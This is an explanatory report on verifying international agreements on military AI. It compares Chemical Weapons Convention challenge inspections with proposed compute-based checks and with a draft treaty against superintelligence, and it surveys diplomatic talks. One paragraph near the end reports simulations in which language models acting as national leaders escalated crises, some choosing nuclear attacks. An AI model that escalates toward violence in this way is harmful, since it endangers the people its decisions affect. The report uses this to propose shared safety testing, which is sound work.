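A right to withdraw is still better than an exclusion in one respect, because a state that withdraws has to announce it and wait, whereas a state can run an excluded military programme as it likes from the start without telling anyone. The delay is useful only if other members can see what the departing state is preparing, which is an argument for combining a right to withdraw with inspection. States can also stop cooperating without withdrawing. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

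### How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers armed forces

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Under Article I, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The article makes no exception for armed forces, which were the main reason for the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections.

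Armies still have lawful uses for toxic chemicals, so Article II lists purposes that the convention does not prohibit, including industry, medicine, research, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not rely on poisoning people. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit this purpose. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has made yet. It allows a waterworks to keep chlorine but forbids an army to put it in shells. An army may keep nerve agent to test its gas masks, but a country's whole stock of the most dangerous agents may not exceed one tonne.

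The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that have a military purpose, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention covers military chemicals from the start and requires the state to show that their purpose is permitted. The convention also requires the quantity to fit that purpose, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Testing masks, for example, does not take 50 tonnes of nerve agent. For AI, the amount of computing power might serve as a similar check.

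OPCW inspectors had carried out more than 7,000 inspections by 2019, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012, but they kept destroying their weapons under inspection until they finished. Syria is the worst failure. It joined in 2013 under threat of American attack and gave up its declared stockpile, but a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The members suspended some of its rights in 2021.

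The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also binds armed forces, but it has no inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. A treaty that covers armed forces may therefore achieve little if nobody can check compliance.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to declared sites. Under Article IX of the convention, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including a secret military base. The timetable is in an annex that the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reprints. Suppose one member suspects another of making nerve agent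 at an army base:

1. The accusing state sends its request and supporting evidence to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 members. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither of the two states involved may take part.
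3. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the director-general tells the accused state which site they want to see.
4. The accused state has 24 hours after their arrival to accept the boundary they propose or suggest a wider one. Within 12 hours of their arrival it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours.
5. The two sides may argue about the boundary for up to 72 hours more. Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits, check departing vehicles and take samples of air and soil from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary.
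6. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their landing.
7. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.
8. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and a final report follows after the inspected state has commented on a draft. The council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right.

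A state that received the minimum notice and used every permitted delay could keep the inspectors out for five days:

12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours

It could empty a filing cabinet in that time, but removing every trace of nerve agent from a factory would be much harder.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the state negotiate what the team may see, under a procedure called managed access. The state may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present, so that the samples do not reveal what else the base makes. It may also let the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part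 of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

Britain tested the rules for challenge inspections at its own secret sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that a British official told a workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided that the staff prepared carefully. The trials also showed that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful. Trials in Britain and elsewhere are good evidence that secrecy does not make inspection of military sites impossible, although they used teams of only about ten people and no host was trying to conceal a real weapons programme.

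### Why nobody has requested one

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not requested one. Tucker lists three things that discourage requests: the political consequences, the risk of exposing intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. When reports of new attacks appeared in 2014, Trapp writes, members seem to have thought a formal request politically too risky, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. The OPCW instead set up fact-finding missions with Syria's consent. These missions could start work, but no treaty text set their procedures or standard of proof, which made it easier for Syria and Russia to attack their findings. In 2013 the Executive Council had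 also ordered the OPCW to inspect any further Syrian site that a member identified, but nobody used that power either.

After a chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. That would have been the lawful course, and it would finally have tested the procedure. But the three governments wanted to punish Syria quickly, and an inspection could only have established facts.

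The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, though nobody can measure this. But using it requires one government to accuse another in public. Routine inspections avoid this problem because the OPCW chooses the sites. A treaty on AI would do better to rely mainly on automatic or random visits.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Chemical weapons inspectors can take samples away for analysis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar check in nuclear arms control. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but only one was banned, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. An inspector can't yet examine a model's weights and conclude, in a way other experts would accept, that the model will not do something dangerous.

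Inspectors could more easily check how much computing power a state has and what it does with it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine rules for training and deployment that use thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what the state says it is. They would also have to confirm that no large amount of undeclared work is going on, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

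| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a protected log of what each chip has run | Unsolved technical problems, and a state may not trust the chip's maker |
| Taps on the network | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Estimate how hard the chips have worked | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
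| Whistleblowers | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between staff | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Look for violations by spying | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The sensors would support a kind of accounting. Suppose that 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors re-run samples of the declared work on trusted computers and are satisfied about 7 million of them. At the same speed and efficiency as before, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours would allow:

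200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 operations

This evidence would show that nobody had used those chips for a secret training run of 10^24 operations, but it could not rule out a run of 10^23.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident of detecting violations of this size. But for now, a determined state could probably get around checks that depend on chips, taps and sensors, because much of the technology doesn't exist or hasn't been tested against an adversary. Checks that depend on people could start sooner.

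Secret state projects are the hardest case, because most of the technical checks work only in data centres that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments run the main projects and have ample means to cheat. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count what leaves the factories and investigate any that go missing. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites that would each be hard to find.

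Counting new chips misses those a government already owns. To learn about these, inspectors would depend on intelligence and on people inside the project. But staff at a military laboratory have passed loyalty checks and could go to prison for talking. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme only after it had been running for about 15 years.

Managed access could work quite well in a declared military data centre. Inspectors could count chips and read power meters while staff hid screens, code and data. A sealed device could report only whether the work matched the declaration, much as a chemical test can report only whether a banned substance is present. The five-day delay would be a serious problem for evidence in a file, which anyone can delete in seconds, but it matters less for a building full of chips with its own power supply.

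These checks would not reveal how armed forces use AI in battle, because a drone can run a small model on a single chip, far below the scale they cover. They would work much better for verifying a limit on training powerful models than for verifying a rule about choosing targets.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most complete draft treaty with this kind of verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that campaigns against building AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits:

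| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 operations, but below the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Holding more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Even at full speed, a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring would need about two years to reach the ban on new training:

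10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 63 million seconds

The draft's limits bind each state as well as the companies in its territory, with no military exclusion. A coalition body could allow activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but either leading country could veto its decisions.

An American intelligence agency that wanted to train a model on its archives with more than 10^22 operations would have to give the coalition's staff supervised access to all the code and data. Chinese and American inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The draft calls for access logs and protection against copying, and its notes mention classified data. Even so, it requires far more access than the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose managed-access rules let the host put secret papers away.

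The military could still use the models it already has, for example to select targets. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it limits training and research that leads toward superintelligence. It therefore covers almost all military development but does not restrict most military use.

The draft's inspection rules also look weaker than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention in one respect. Challenge inspections must be approved by an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China and whose decisions to act need consensus. Either country could therefore apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Convention, an accused state has no vote, and the inspection goes ahead unless 31 other states vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's own intelligence services.

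The thresholds would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken 27 times as many. They therefore also want to restrict research, which would be much harder to verify than chips, especially in a military laboratory. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

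### Small groups and shared test results

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) expects much less from treaties. Deeks, a law professor who had recently been a lawyer at the US National Security Council, thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model and that rules for military and intelligence AI will develop much as rules for hacking by governments have. States have struggled to agree globally on what hacking is acceptable. They have made more progress at home and among close allies, and have used sanctions, prosecutions, espionage and covert action against adversaries. Deeks expects the same pattern for AI unless an international crisis changes governments' minds.

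This matches practice in military aviation, where allies but not rivals examine one another's airworthiness authorities. A group of allies can also begin without waiting for the most reluctant government. The weakness is that states seldom fear their allies' military AI. The American directive on autonomous weapons, for example, may reassure Canada but gives China little reason to slow down.

Rival states might accept measures that don't limit their weapons. Fujimoto and Benz recommend the Cold War practice of confidence-building, in which states reduce risk by being more open with each other. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, without giving up any ships. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, proposed that states share information about how they test military AI.

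Governments could extend this to the test results themselves, if they choose the tests carefully. A ministry would not tell a rival how well its models find security flaws, but it might share how often they make a crisis worse. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which researchers had five language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. A later study found catastrophic behaviour in simulations with 12 newer models.

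Those models are old now, but the test would still be useful. Two rivals could agree on a set of simulated crises, run their own military models through them and exchange only the rate of unprovoked escalation. Each would benefit if the other fixed a model that tended to start wars. But neither could be sure that the other had tested the model it actually used, so a good result would prove little. A bad result would be more believable, but a state would have little reason to report one unless its rival did the same.

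### Talks between governments in late 2026

Governments discuss military AI in several forums, none of which has produced binding rules. The UN talks on autonomous weapons cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They work by consensus, so one country can block a result. Their mandate called for them to finish by a review conference in November 2026.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, affirming that international law applies to such systems and asking governments for their views. A year later, it called for informal talks in Geneva during 2026. The Assembly's other work on AI excludes military uses. For example, the scientific panel and regular dialogue on AI governance that it created in August 2025 are both limited to non-military matters.

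Support from the leading powers has shrunk at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next document, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. All three documents were voluntary, so the refusals are more discouraging for anyone hoping for a treaty with inspections. The refusals also support Deeks's prediction, although a group without either leading power may be too small to have much effect.

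Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that the compact should cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The list neither includes nor excludes defence, so it is still unclear whether the compact would bind armed forces. Incident disclosure would be the easiest part to extend to them, because governments have already accepted a duty to report accidents in military reactors.
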